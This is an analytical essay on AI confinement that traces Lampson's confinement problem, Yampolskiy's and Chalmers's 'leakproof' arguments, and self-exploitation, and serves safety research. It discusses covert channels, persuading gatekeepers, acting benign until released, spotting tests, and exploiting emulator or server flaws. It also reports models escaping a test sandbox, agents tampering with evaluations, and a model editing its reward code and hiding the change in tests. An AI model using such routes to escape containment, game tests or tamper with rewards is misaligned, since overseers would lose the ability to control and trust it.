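# Leakproofing AI systems: self-exploitation, isolation and Yampolskiy's confinement problem

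## The confinement problem and where it came from

In AI safety, leakproofing is the attempt to keep an AI system in an isolated environment so that neither the system nor any unauthorised information gets out. People may want to study or use a system before they know how it will behave, and it may be better than they are at skills that could help it evade control, such as finding software flaws or persuading people. Letting it act freely carries a risk they cannot estimate, but they would learn little about it without running it. They therefore run it in a closed environment, watch what it does and try to let only the useful results out.

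Containment is the general name for restricting an AI system to an environment that it cannot leave, and from which it cannot influence the outside, without permission. Many writers say "boxing" or "confinement" instead, and Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in guidelines for containment software, treat the three words as equivalent. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), however, uses "confinement" only for restrictions built into the AI system, such as a metal box that shields radio emissions, and "containment" for a wider class that also includes measures in the rest of the world.

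Most of this literature is about superintelligence, a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual field, but confinement is already a practical problem with much less capable systems. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reported that several of its models had left an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and gained access to another company's infrastructure, according to Philosophy News' *When AI Escapes the Sandbox*.

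### Lampson's customer and the untrusted program

The confinement problem comes from computer security and is about forty years older than its AI version. Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, described it in the three-page *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He was writing about shared computers, which ran different people's programs side by side. A customer wants a program, which Lampson calls the service, to process confidential data. Somebody else owns the service and may be keeping its workings secret. For example, a firm might run its payroll through an outsider's tax program. The firm will pay for the tax figures, but it doesn't want the program's owner to learn anything about its staff's salaries.

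Ordinary access control does not settle this. It can stop the service from reading files that the customer has not handed over, but the service has to read the payroll to do its job. Lampson saw that the service could still harm the customer by doing the job badly or by leaking the customer's input to the service's owner. He set bad work aside. He knew of no general technical remedy for it short of certifying the program, and a cheated customer at least has the wrong outputs as evidence for a claim, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign. The confinement problem concerns only leaks. It is the problem of running a program so that it "cannot transmit information to any other program except its caller".

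Lampson wanted to be able to confine any program, whatever its author intended. He did not require every program to keep working under confinement, and he accepted that a misbehaving one might be trapped by its own attempt to get out. Because the guarantee did not depend on intent, it appealed decades later to people who could not tell what an AI system would try to do.

Lampson collected examples of leaks and sorted the routes into three kinds. Storage channels are places where the service can write and an outsider can read, at once or later. For example, the owner could open a temporary file before the service deletes it. Legitimate channels are routes that the designers meant to carry information. Lampson's example is the bill, since the owner must get a copy and the service could pick an amount that encodes something in the customer's data. Covert channels are routes that nobody meant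 to carry information. For example, a service can alternate between heavy and light work, and another program on the same machine can detect the changes in load.

"Legitimate" in this scheme describes the route, which may still carry a message the customer would never have allowed. Later writers on computer security drew the boundaries differently and counted some abuses of storage, such as signalling through file locks, as covert channels.

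### The four rules

Lampson's rules require the confined program to be memoryless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one run to the next. Otherwise it could collect a customer's data and hand them over the next time its owner called it. If the program is memoryless, the rule of *total isolation* is enough by itself to confine it. This rule states that "a confined program shall make no calls on any other program". Lampson thought this quite impractical. Even opening a file involves a request to the supervisor, the part of the operating system that manages the machine, and innocent-looking requests of that sort can leak data.

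*Transitivity* relaxes the ban. A confined program may call other programs, provided that each is either confined too or trusted by the customer. The supervisor has to be trusted, since nobody can confine it, so its writers must make it deserve that trust. They would have to list every channel and block each one. Lampson believed that the number of channels was surprisingly large, though finite. He also doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify them all in a system "of even moderate complexity", and for the sake of argument he treated his own examples as the full list.

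To deal with the legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed *masking*, in which the caller, rather than the confined program, determines what goes into them. He admitted that it seems absurd to let customers write their own bills, but industrial purchasing works the same way. The buyer computes the price from a published specification, and the seller can refuse the order. *Enforcement* requires the supervisor to hold the program's effect on the covert channels to what the caller specified, for instance by slowing the program down or adding dummy disk activity.

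Enforcement may take substantial resources, so Lampson offered a less demanding option to customers who can accept some leakage, which is to limit the capacity of the covert channels. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) states the guarantee that remains when a channel stays open: if it carries at most *C* bits per message and the service sends *n* messages, the owner learns at most *nC* bits. Lampson estimated that a restricted form of bill would reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". Even a small cap leaves the customer at some risk, because ten bits are enough to identify one entry in a list of 1,024.

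### Yampolskiy's definition

People had proposed confining advanced machines before anyone connected the idea to Lampson's note. In 1986 Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his writing on nanotechnology, suggested confining machines of more than human ability so that people could safely study and use their outputs. In 2008 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an "oracle AI" that would only answer questions. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that a useful system cannot be fully sealed, as part of a discussion of a "leakproof" singularity (the singularity is a hypothetical runaway growth in machine intelligence).

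Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, adopted Chalmers's word and connected it to computer security. In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2012), he defines the Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem as the challenge of restricting an artificially intelligent entity to an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless a "confinement authority" authorises it. He describes a system that breaks this confinement as having escaped.

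"Escape" here includes sending a single unauthorised message, even if the software never copies itself to another machine. Anything the authority has approved does not count as an escape, even if it would in everyday use.

In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy restates the older problem for general readers. His example of a legitimate channel is a text terminal, and for a covert one he imagines a system sending signals by controlling its processor's cooling fan. He lists Lampson's four rules as "Laws of Confinement", and a survey, *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), likewise describes "Confinement Rules" as the minimum requirements for effective confinement. This is slightly misleading, because total isolation and transitivity are alternatives in Lampson's note, and a program that makes no calls doesn't need a rule about which programs it may call.

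Yampolskiy's essay also omits two things that were in Lampson's note. Lampson had three kinds of channel, while the essay has only two, legitimate and covert. This probably matters little, because a forbidden message left in a file is an unauthorised exchange however the channels are classified. Omitting the memoryless condition is more serious. A system that learns from its tests, or keeps notes from one task to the next, breaks that condition by design, and for many purposes people want it to.

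### The article, the book and the survey

Yampolskiy's "Leakproofing the Singularity: Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem" appeared in volume 19 of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, on pages 194 to 214. The publisher's record dates it 1 January 2012. His university library's copy of the abstract has a 2011 copyright line, which may be why the article is sometimes dated 2011.

Three years later, in April 2015, Yampolskiy announced his book *Artificial Superintelligence: A Futuristic Approach*. Chapman and Hall/CRC published it that June, although at least one listing gives the year as 2016. The confinement material is in chapter 8 of ten, "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem (and Solution)". Yampolskiy's own claims are more modest than the word "Solution" suggests. In the article's abstract, he says only that his protocol might delay the harmful effects of a singularity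 while people benefit from the system. In the later essay, he calls long-term, secure confinement unlikely and hopes to give researchers "a little more time".

The third work, Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2014), reviews proposals for handling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that would match or exceed people across a wide variety of domains. The proposals cover measures for society at large, external constraints on AGI systems, and designs that would make such systems safe from within. Sotala and Yampolskiy give confinement one subsection and count it among the most promising medium-term options, along with regulation and oracle AI. Their long-term list leaves it out and includes value learning (having a system learn human values) and human-like architectures. The survey is cited as both 2014 and 2015 because it went online in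 December 2014 in a 2015 volume of *Physica Scripta*.

Of the three, the article is the usual reference for the confinement problem itself. *Guillotine* (2025), a paper on isolating hostile models, still cites it for an overview of the earlier debate. *Guillotine* argues that this debate never reached the level of systems engineering, and presents its own account of confinement as probably the first that does.

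### What changes when the confined program is intelligent

Yampolskiy borrowed nearly all of Lampson's vocabulary, which makes their problems look more alike than they are. Lampson wanted to protect one customer's data. The customer knows which data those are, and confinement works if none of them reach the service's owner. Yampolskiy wants to protect everyone outside the container, which is the hardware, software and rules that hold the AI system. There is no list of secrets to check, because a message with nothing confidential in it might still do damage through what somebody does after reading it.

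The opponent is also different. In Lampson's version, the program's owner wants the data and uses the program to get it out. The owner can decide in advance what a given bill will mean. In the AI version, the system itself is the opponent, and it may have no partner outside. This makes some leaks harder, since a coded signal is useless if nobody is looking for it. But Lampson could assume that the program would do only what its author had thought of beforehand, and that assumption no longer holds for an AI system.

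Lampson's cap on leakage depends on that limit more than it seems to. An ordinary program has no reason to use its few bits to leak the most damaging fact in the data. Schroeder de Witt argues that a system able to reason about its situation could do so, if it and the receiver share enough background to settle on the same fact. One bit is enough to tell an outsider whether a particular person has a particular illness, so the customer can be harmed even when the cap holds. By his account, a limit on leakage also limits harm only if the sender does not reason strategically, the two sides lack the common background, or the remaining capacity is too small for even the single worst fact. His argument concerns two or more cooperating systems, whereas he reads Yampolskiy's article as about one system and its information flows. But limiting information can also fail to limit harm in Yampolskiy's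 setting, once the receiver is a person who will act on what the system writes.

Lampson's customer limits what the service may read because the data are confidential, and what the service knows is harmless as long as it cannot pass it on. Yampolskiy's definition is about *exchange*, so it also covers information going in. What a system learns about its container, or about the people who run it, could help it get out. The confinement chapter in *Artificial Superintelligence* has one heading for "Information In-Leaking" and another for preventing it, and *Guillotine* describes an AI box as something that limits what a model could "learn and do". But a system that knows very little about the world can give only limited help with it.

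The largest change, I would argue on Lampson's own wording, is hidden in a phrase that he had no reason to dwell on.

The confined program may not transmit information to anyone "except its caller", who is exempt because they own the data and want the result. In Yampolskiy's problem, the caller is the person most at risk, because they read what the system writes and can be manipulated by it. Security specialists call this social engineering, which means getting past a barrier by manipulating the people who guard it. Social engineering is the first attack in the chapter's list of escape paths, and *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* also identifies human oversight as a source of weakness in confinement.

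Masking does not help here, because the user would have to know the system's answer in advance, and a user who knew it would not need to ask the question. A bill is different because the customer can compute it from a price list.

Lampson treated confinement as a constraint that someone imposes on a program while it runs, not as a property of the program. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, instead lists being contained alongside being intelligent or moral, as a trait that a machine has or lacks. Both descriptions make sense for a capable system, because someone imposes the constraint, but whether it holds depends partly on what the system can do. A container that is good enough for one system may therefore fail with another.

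### Two hard cases

If a system under test rewrites part of its own process but sends nothing out, it has not escaped under Yampolskiy's definition, because it has exchanged no information with the outside. Lampson's older conditions are stricter here. If the change lasts into the next run, the program is no longer memoryless, so Lampson's conditions no longer guarantee that it won't leak, even though nothing has leaked yet.

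Whether the change matters also depends on what the container is for. In an earlier paper, *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock and colleagues call for a container in which people can run tests safely and reliably, and they list tampering with the test environment among the dangers. By that standard, a system that alters itself during a test may invalidate the test without leaving the container. The testers would then be measuring a different system from the one they think they are measuring, and they may release it based on the result.

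Other authors treat self-alteration as a separate matter. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* uses the term "takeoff limits" for measures that restrict a system's ability to improve itself repeatedly, and treats containment as one of several uses for them. *Guillotine* reports no known earlier work that proposed detailed technical ways to stop a model from inappropriately inspecting its own state. So it seems fairest to say that the self-altering system has not escaped, and that a container built only to prevent escape would be a poor place to test it.

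The other case is a misleading answer that the authority has approved. An operator asks which of two materials is safer for a pressure vessel, the system names the worse one, and the operator believes it. The question was permitted, the answer came through the text terminal, and nothing else crossed the boundary. Read literally, Yampolskiy's definition does not count this as an escape. Lampson would have classed it as bad work, an injury he set aside because a cheated customer has the wrong output as evidence. That reasoning assumes the customer can recognise a wrong output, but someone consulting a system more capable than any available expert may not find out until the vessel fails.

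The definition has problems whether "authorised" is read narrowly or broadly. On a narrow reading, the authority permitted only an honest answer, so a misleading one was never authorised. Nobody at the boundary could then tell whether an escape had taken place without first knowing whether the answer was true. A broad reading avoids this problem but has a worse one. If the system persuades the authority to let it out, the release is authorised, so a complete failure of confinement does not count as an escape. Yampolskiy can hardly have meant that, since his chapter includes social engineering among the escape paths.

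It is probably more workable to reserve "escape" for unauthorised exchange, and not to count permission for release as authorisation if the system obtained it by deceit. A misleading answer would then be treated as a harm in its own right, whether or not it leads to an escape. Sealing the container more tightly does not prevent that harm. Preventing it requires some control over the answers themselves, which Yampolskiy's proposal attempts to provide by limiting what the system can say.

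## Chalmers's argument that a useful system cannot be fully sealed

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, considers a container in which people control a system's answers by asking it nothing and only watching, and concludes that even watching keeps the container from being fully sealed. He divides the precautions people might take with advanced AI into internal constraints, which concern a system's design and values, and external constraints, such as containment, which concern its relations with people. He wants containment partly because designers who have tried to make a system benign will still want to verify that they succeeded before it has free access to the world.

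### A simulated world with no exit

Chalmers proposes creating the first AI systems of human level and above in a virtual world, a simulated environment that runs inside a computer. A robot would compete with people for space and energy and could injure them, whereas a simulated agent can do as it likes in its own world without acting directly on ours. Its makers can observe its behaviour and internal processing in many environments, and decide later whether to give it access to anything else.

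Chalmers calls the ideal version the leakproof singularity. The designers would write the laws of the simulated world so that no action inside it could lead out. He contrasts this with *The Matrix*, in which people trapped in a simulation can leave by taking a red pill. In a world without such an exit, systems might even design better successors for many generations, perhaps up to superintelligence, while people watched.

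Chalmers had presented the idea more hopefully at the Singularity Summit in New York in October 2009. Wood (2009), in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, reports four rules from the talk: create AI in simulated worlds, no red pills, no external input, go slow. In the published paper, Chalmers weakens "no external input" to "minimize input" and treats the leakproof world as an ideal that nobody can reach.

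### The argument from observation

The paper gives two arguments in quick succession, and they support different conclusions. The one about observation runs as follows:

1. A system is useful or interesting to people only if it has some effect on them.
2. At the very least, they must be able to observe it.
3. Observing a virtual environment lets some information out of it, and that information affects the observers.
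4. So a virtual environment that lets nothing out is of no use or interest to anyone.

Chalmers concludes that a truly leakproof singularity is "impossible, or at least pointless". The simulated world could be leakproof only if nobody ever looked at it, and then there would be no reason to build it.

Chalmers's argument is hard to dispute, partly because its conclusion is so limited. It holds for any system, however weak. A simulated ant colony leaks in this sense as soon as somebody looks at the screen, but that puts nobody in danger.

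How much information leaks also depends on how people observe the system. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his later reply to commentators, Chalmers imagines superintelligent beings who leave millions of simulated universes running unattended and gather statistics at the end. He thinks they might well find ways to make such simulations nearly harmless to themselves, and that the greatest danger of leakage comes from observed simulations. Gathering statistics is also a form of observation, so these universes are not leakproof either, but a table of averages gives their inhabitants far less opportunity to influence anyone than a live view would.

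### From leaked information to an open exit

"Some information gets out" does not entail "the system gets out". A prison camera sends the guards pictures of a prisoner all day, and the prisoner stays in the cell. To reach the stronger conclusion, Chalmers needs premises about the people who are watching:

1. People control the exit. The makers will presumably have some means of giving the system internet access, machinery or a robot body, and many of its potential benefits may depend on their using it.
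2. What they observe influences whether they use it.
3. A superintelligence that understands people can work out what would lead them to use it.
4. So if a superintelligence with that understanding wants to get out, it will.

Chalmers concludes that confining a superintelligence to a virtual world is "almost certainly impossible". This is much more alarming than his claim about observation, because the system itself escapes, but it applies to far fewer cases, since it concerns only a superintelligence that wants to leave. It is also a probabilistic judgement about human psychology, whereas the claim about observation nearly follows from the meaning of "leakproof".

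Chalmers argues that a system could persuade its gatekeepers, the people who can let it out or act on what it says, without deceiving them. It could say that, once outside, it would cure diseases or save people who will otherwise die within months, and the offer might be honest. He expects a superintelligence to find persuading them straightforward because it could reverse-engineer human psychology, and he cites role-played escape experiments in support. Even without a conversation, a superintelligence that had read human texts could model its observers and behave in whatever way would make them let it out.

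The least secure part of the argument is the premise that a superintelligence can find something that works, because it assumes that something would work. A superintelligence may find the most persuasive message available, but even that message might fail. Fewer messages could work if the gatekeeper sees only a yes or a no, or cannot open the exit alone. If the gatekeepers had resolved never to open the exit, the premise would need a separate defence.

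Chalmers's own plan, however, largely supplies that defence. People watch the simulated world to decide whether to grant access, so behaviour that seems benign to them must be enough for them to grant it. A system with other aims would only have to learn what seems benign to them and behave that way until they let it out.

Evaluators already face a mild form of this difficulty with current models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model's output so often stated that it was being tested. The evaluator could observe the model's behaviour but could not tell whether it would last outside the test. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that includes the control of simulated robots, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes where its reasoning showed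 suspicion of a test, and in 39% of those where it did not. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since the more blatant hazards may also look more like tests, and the benchmark found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. Still, if the pattern holds more widely, people who watch a simulation will tend to overestimate a system's safety.

Later writers have sometimes conflated the two conclusions. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) classes powerful AI systems as "uncontainable" and supports this with Chalmers's remark that a leakproof system is impossible or pointless. That remark is about information leaving any environment that people watch, so it cannot show that a powerful system will escape. His later statement about superintelligence would be better support, but anyone who relies on it must also accept the premises about gatekeepers. The argument from observation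 also does not defeat confinement as Yampolskiy defines it, because the people in charge have authorised the observation.

### Information leaking in

Chalmers adds a second condition, that information must not leak *in*, because a system that knew nothing about people would have trouble manipulating them. People should not communicate directly with the systems or give them information about humanity. Wood reports that in the 2009 talk Chalmers called this the key to a controllable singularity. The observers would also have to hide their reactions, because a system that could see what pleased or alarmed them could learn to steer them.

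A system kept ignorant of the real world cannot help with real-world problems, which is why Fox calls a completely contained machine pointless. He credits the thought to Chalmers, although Chalmers uses "pointless" to describe a world that nobody can observe. The difference matters because people might learn a great deal about minds by watching agents who had never heard of Earth, even though they could not ask those agents for a cancer drug. To get one, they would have to give the agents information about biology and medicine, which would also reveal a fair amount about human bodies and what people fear. Even Fox's example of harmless input, an introductory physics textbook, was written to hold a student's attention, so a capable reader could infer something about students from it.

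Chalmers also thinks a simulated world will unavoidably contain some information about the people who design it. If its physical constants were all round numbers in base ten, for example, an inhabitant might guess that its makers counted in tens. He jokes that the world could have an "unintelligent design" movement, which would look for flaws that revealed its creators' weaknesses. He advises designers to minimise such quirks and any other hint that the world was designed, but he expects a superintelligence to find some they missed. Even without evidence of designers, it might plan for the possibility that they exist, for instance by behaving well, since it would lose little by doing so and would benefit if somebody were watching.

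*What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests why the hints would be hard to remove. The real world is large enough to plausibly explain how an AI system came to exist, and it holds far more computing power than the system needs to run. Artificial environments usually lack both, and their laws tend to look like those of a video game with an AI attached. The supplement is arguing against a different plan, that of making a deployed system doubt that the real world is real. Even a system that has known only one world, and so has nothing to compare it with, would have some reason to suspect that its world had makers if nothing there could explain where its inhabitants came from.

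Current models are already fairly good at a related task, telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. The score was how often a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. These results do not show that a sealed agent would realize its world was simulated, because the researchers asked the models directly, and the models had been trained on human writing, from which they had probably learned a good deal about how people test AI. Models are less likely to raise the matter unprompted. *SayDo* found that they rarely remarked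 that their surroundings were simulated, although the camera images were not photorealistic, but they may have noticed without mentioning it.

Designers can remove some of the hints. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that signs of test awareness were much more common in traditional evaluations than in real use, but in simulated deployments all three measured rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Making a test more like our world works for models that already know that world. It would defeat Chalmers's purpose, because the surest way to make a simulation resemble real life is to fill it with information about real people. A strange and simple world would reveal less about them, but it may look more obviously designed.

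Other hints come from the purpose of the test, so a more realistic environment will not remove them. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks its evaluators look for arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably do not yet give to models. A model that knows how people normally use it could reasonably suspect from the task alone that it is being tested.

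### Agents that cannot reach their own code

Simulating a whole physical world, including brains, would take enormous computing power. Chalmers suggests a design that needs less, in which one kind of process runs a world with fairly simple physics and a separate kind runs the agents. Video games often work this way, with the code that decides what a character does running outside the character's simulated body.

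An agent in such a world that examined its own body would find no brain. Chalmers expects these agents to believe in something like Cartesian dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the physical body, and they would be roughly right. He calls this "process dualism" in the *Reply*, because one sort of process drives behaviour and another drives the environment. The term applies whether or not the agents are conscious.

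This helps containment because an agent that cannot find its own processes in its world will have difficulty studying or rewriting them. Chalmers says only that the design makes this harder. The agents might still build computers inside their world and create new AI on them, although the real machine would limit what those computers could do. The design also assumes that no flaw in the simulation could let an action in the world reach the agent's code. A body that acts intelligently without a brain in it is also a large hint that somebody designed the world.

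According to *Guillotine*, runaway self-improvement requires a model that can inspect and update its own or another model's code and weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour). Agents without that access could still learn and invent things, but they could not directly redesign themselves. Chalmers accepts that a singularity could not get far in such a world unless the agents had some special way to monitor and reprogram their own processes, quite unlike human introspection. He thinks this limit "may not be a bad thing", because people could then examine early systems without worrying that one of them would suddenly become far more capable.

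### Removing the barriers

If the observers decide that the systems are likely to be helpful and that making them more capable is desirable, Chalmers would remove the barriers in stages, starting with limited communication. Later, the systems could be connected to bodies or machinery in our world and given access to their own code. If the observers find undesirable properties, they can leave the systems in isolation. Chalmers thinks that switching the simulation off might be unacceptable, because it would be a form of genocide if the systems were conscious, but people could slow it down and work on other systems in other worlds in the meantime.

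He does not explain the order, though there is a sensible case for leaving code access until late. People can stop talking to a system they have come to distrust, but once it has rewritten itself, what they learned by watching it may no longer apply. Starting with communication is harder to square with his own argument that a superintelligence could use conversation to talk its way past every other safeguard, so the order makes sense only for systems too weak to do that.

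Chalmers regards confining a superintelligence as probably hopeless, but he thinks the prospects are better for systems at or somewhat above human level, which are the ones he has in mind. He writes that if we avoid red pills and communication, we can reasonably expect at least an initial period in which we observe such systems without giving them control over our world. He considers this almost certainly safer than building AI in physical bodies. The comparison omits software without a body but with internet access, which is how many people now use AI, though his gatekeepers would withhold that access.

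Chalmers meant the virtual world to be only one of several safeguards. Three of the seven maxims in his summary concern it. The other four concern values and pace, and include giving early systems an aversion to creating successors. He also warns that financial or military competition may lead developers to ignore such constraints. He tentatively places the observers' decision at the point where the systems begin to design others as intelligent as themselves.

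## Self-exploitation: when a system can use flaws in its own code

Self-exploitation is an AI system's use of a flaw in its own code or components to gain abilities its designers did not give it. Chalmers's simulated agents would struggle to rewrite themselves because their own processes run outside their world. A software flaw can remove that protection by letting what a system computes affect the code that runs it.

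*The AGI Containment Problem* illustrates the idea with a system made of two components that pass data to each other. One component has a memory flaw, so certain inputs make it overwrite memory that it should not change. If the other component produces such an input, by accident or on purpose, the system may start running instructions that nobody wrote for it. In his talk on the paper, James Babcock called this "self-exploitation" and described one module setting off the fault in another "by thinking a malformed thought". A thought here is an intermediate result, such as a number that one part of the program passes to the next, so the system can trigger the fault without opening a file or sending a message.

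A program can normally do only what its code provides for. If a system's code has no way to open a network connection, the system cannot open one, however intelligent it is. Self-exploitation removes that limit. The system may still be contained by other barriers, such as a sandbox (a restricted environment for running untrusted programs), but it could now probe them with tools it has made itself, and perhaps switch off any checks that run inside its own process.

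The paper concedes that it "isn't obvious" how a system would become able to run arbitrary code within its own process. It suggests that the system could use a memory flaw or a feature that the developers added deliberately.

### Self-exploitation and three similar things

The paper's example is an AI trained to get the highest possible score at Super Mario. Suppose one component reads the screen and another plans moves. The AI plays on an emulator, a program that imitates a games console, and the emulator runs on a server.

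Self-exploitation would happen if a flaw in the player's own code made its planner mishandle a value from the screen reader, and the player could then run new instructions inside its own process.

In permitted self-modification, the developers give the player a tool for writing new planning modules, and it uses the tool. The new code might be identical in the two cases, but here the developers chose to allow it. That choice affects how easily people can detect unwanted changes. Babcock and colleagues suggest using a tripwire (a check that halts a system when it shows signs of a forbidden action or change) to detect self-modification. Developers could build one without knowing how future systems will reason, because it does not depend on what the system is thinking. It works best when every change is suspicious, because once developers permit some changes, the tripwire has to distinguish those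 from the rest.

Reward tampering means changing the mechanism that scores a system instead of doing the task being scored. The player would be tampering if it overwrote its score counter. If it instead found a place in the game where it could collect the same coins forever, that would be reward hacking, in which a system exploits a badly chosen measure without changing it.

Overwriting the counter is also different from changing the player's goal. A system's utility function is the rule by which it ranks outcomes. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) recommends extra protection against changes to this function, which it calls utility function security, because so much depends on that one component. A system might leave its utility function unchanged even if it could change it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) cites formal work on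 when a rational agent that can modify its own utility function will preserve its goals and when it will subvert them, which depends on how the agent judges a change. A player that judges by its present goal has reason to reject any change that would make it stop pursuing points, while one that judges by the number it will receive afterwards has reason to adopt a rule that gives every outcome the maximum.

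Finally, the player might attack the test environment by exploiting a flaw in the emulator, which is part of the test, not the player. According to *BenchShield* (2026), agents that use software tools "routinely" exploit tests in simpler ways, by tampering with the state of an evaluation or reading hidden answers, in tests of coding, terminal use, web browsing and desktop work.

These categories overlap because "reward tampering" describes what a system changes, while the other terms describe how it gains the ability to change things. If a player used a fault in its own planner to overwrite its score, that would be both self-exploitation and reward tampering.

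### The Mario thought experiment

The player first learns to run and jump. To get the best possible score, it would explore everything else the game allows and come across effects that people call bugs. It has no manual listing the effects the programmers intended, so a bug is part of its world, much as electricity is part of ours. Human players have used bugs to create useful objects, skip levels and jump straight to the victory screen. An AI that did the same would go against the designers' intentions but cross no technical boundary, since it would still only be pressing buttons.

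Some human players have gone further and used bugs to make the console run arbitrary instructions. If the AI did this, it would cross from the game into the console's computing environment, where it could write its own score. The game stores the score in 32 bits, and one of them records whether the number is negative. The largest possible score is therefore 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647, which ordinary play could never reach.

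If the player's goal referred to that field in the game, the player would now have nothing left to gain. But it may be able to receive a higher score than the game can store. The Arcade Learning Environment, which lets AI systems play Atari games, converts scores to a wider number format before showing them to the system. If the Mario set-up did the same with an eight-byte format, the maximum would be 2⁶³ − 1, more than four billion times larger. To receive that score, the player would have to cross from the emulated console to the server and alter the software that passes the score on. Whether it has any reason to do so may therefore depend on a number format that its developers never thought about.

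Once it was running code on the server, the player might discover that people exist, that computing power is available on the internet, and that other games of Mario are "suffering from low scores". If it reached out to those games without permission, it would cross the server's boundary and so escape in Yampolskiy's sense. The paper says only that the resulting behaviour could be harmless or quite problematic.

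The player pursues the same goal throughout this story and is never hostile. Any harm to other people's computers is a by-product. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 real anecdotes of AI systems surprising their makers, many of them about systems that gamed a training signal or broke a constraint of their environment. It mostly leaves out tests staged to see whether a model would manipulate or coerce someone, so the behaviour generally turned up during research on other subjects. The collection can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is, because the researchers chose the cases for being surprising.

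The flaws in the Mario story are in the game, the emulator and the server's software, not in the player itself, so the story is about reward tampering and attacks on the test environment. The paper later adds flaws in the AI's own components as something else a container has to withstand. A perfectly secure emulator would stop the player in the story but would do nothing about a fault in the player's own planner.

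### The argument and its premises

The general argument behind the story runs as follows:

1. Complex software has flaws, and this includes the software of AI systems and their containers.
2. A capable enough system can find some of those flaws.
3. Many goals would give a system a reason to use them.
4. So a capable system may well use such flaws while people are testing it, even if nobody gave it a harmful goal.

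There is good evidence that complex software has flaws. Babcock and colleagues searched a public database and found that every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they looked at had critical flaws discovered within the previous two years. *The AGI Containment Problem* adds that programmers typically write machine learning libraries without much thought for security, often in languages that do not prevent memory errors. Safer languages help, but programs written in them usually call older libraries without this protection.

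A system can exploit a flaw in its own code only if its intermediate results can trigger that flaw. Most of a language model's computation is fixed arithmetic, which probably offers few opportunities to do this. The code that interprets the model's text and runs its tools probably offers more.

The premise about finding flaws was already plausible when the paper appeared. The Future of Life Institute describes a contest held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which automated systems took minutes to find flaws, repair their own programs and attack their opponents' programs. People would normally have needed weeks or months. The OpenAI models that left their test environment in the summer of 2026 were also doing a cybersecurity exercise at the time.

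A system may find it harder to find a flaw in itself than in another program, because it has to produce exactly the right intermediate result, perhaps without ever having seen its own code. But it may not have to do this deliberately. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, if an accidental fault raised the score, the behaviour that caused it would become more likely to recur. Training could therefore, in principle, build up a form of self-exploitation that the system did not understand. However, most memory faults crash the program, which then earns no points.

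The premise about goals is the most disputed. It relies on instrumental goals, which help with many different ends. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, proposed a list of such "drives" in 2008, and *The AGI Containment Problem* adapts it to systems under test. A system that knows it is being tested will likely aim to pass, even if the test is for a property it lacks, and will likely aim to control the test environment, which would give it information and leverage. A system that guesses there is a world outside will likely aim to influence it, for example by copying itself to other computers. Any system with these aims would have a reason to look for security flaws that helped it achieve them.

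Critics can object that this assumes the drives without showing that a system would have them. The list comes from reasoning about an agent that always chooses whatever best serves its goals, and a trained system may not choose that way. The Mario player might have learned only good habits for moving Mario. It might have no concept of a test and no preference about what happens after the game ends.

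The paper attributes these subgoals to a wide range of motivational systems, "though certainly not all". This is more cautious than the Future of Life Institute's document, which says that for advanced agents "most goals" would by default put the agent at odds with human interests. The qualification meets the objection that the paper treats the drives as universal, but it also makes the premise less informative. The wide range is drawn from all the goals a system could conceivably have, and developers do not pick goals at random from these. Most of the systems they actually train might have these subgoals, or most might not.

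Babcock and colleagues also reply that even if the thesis about drives is false, it may still serve as an upper bound on the difficulty of the problem, since a container that could hold a system with all these drives should also hold a milder one. This is reasonable engineering advice, but it is not evidence that the drives exist. They themselves expect researchers to refuse containment that hampers their work too much, so a container designed for the worst case may go unused.

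In a weaker version of the premise, a system uses a flaw because doing so directly raises its score. The Mario player would then need no drive to survive or copy itself. Researchers can test this version by giving a system access to its own code or scoring and observing what it does.

### Experiments with access to code and scoring

In these experiments, the developers gave the agents permission to edit files, so no agent had to exploit a flaw in itself to get access. The results are evidence about how systems use such access, but not about whether a system could get it through self-exploitation.

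In an early experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game, beginning with flattery, and then gave it the ability to edit the code that computed its reward. The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and in seven of those it also altered tests in a way that hid the change. A model without the earlier training never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials. This suggests that milder gaming can generalise to tampering, though the researchers had designed the series to find out whether that could happen.

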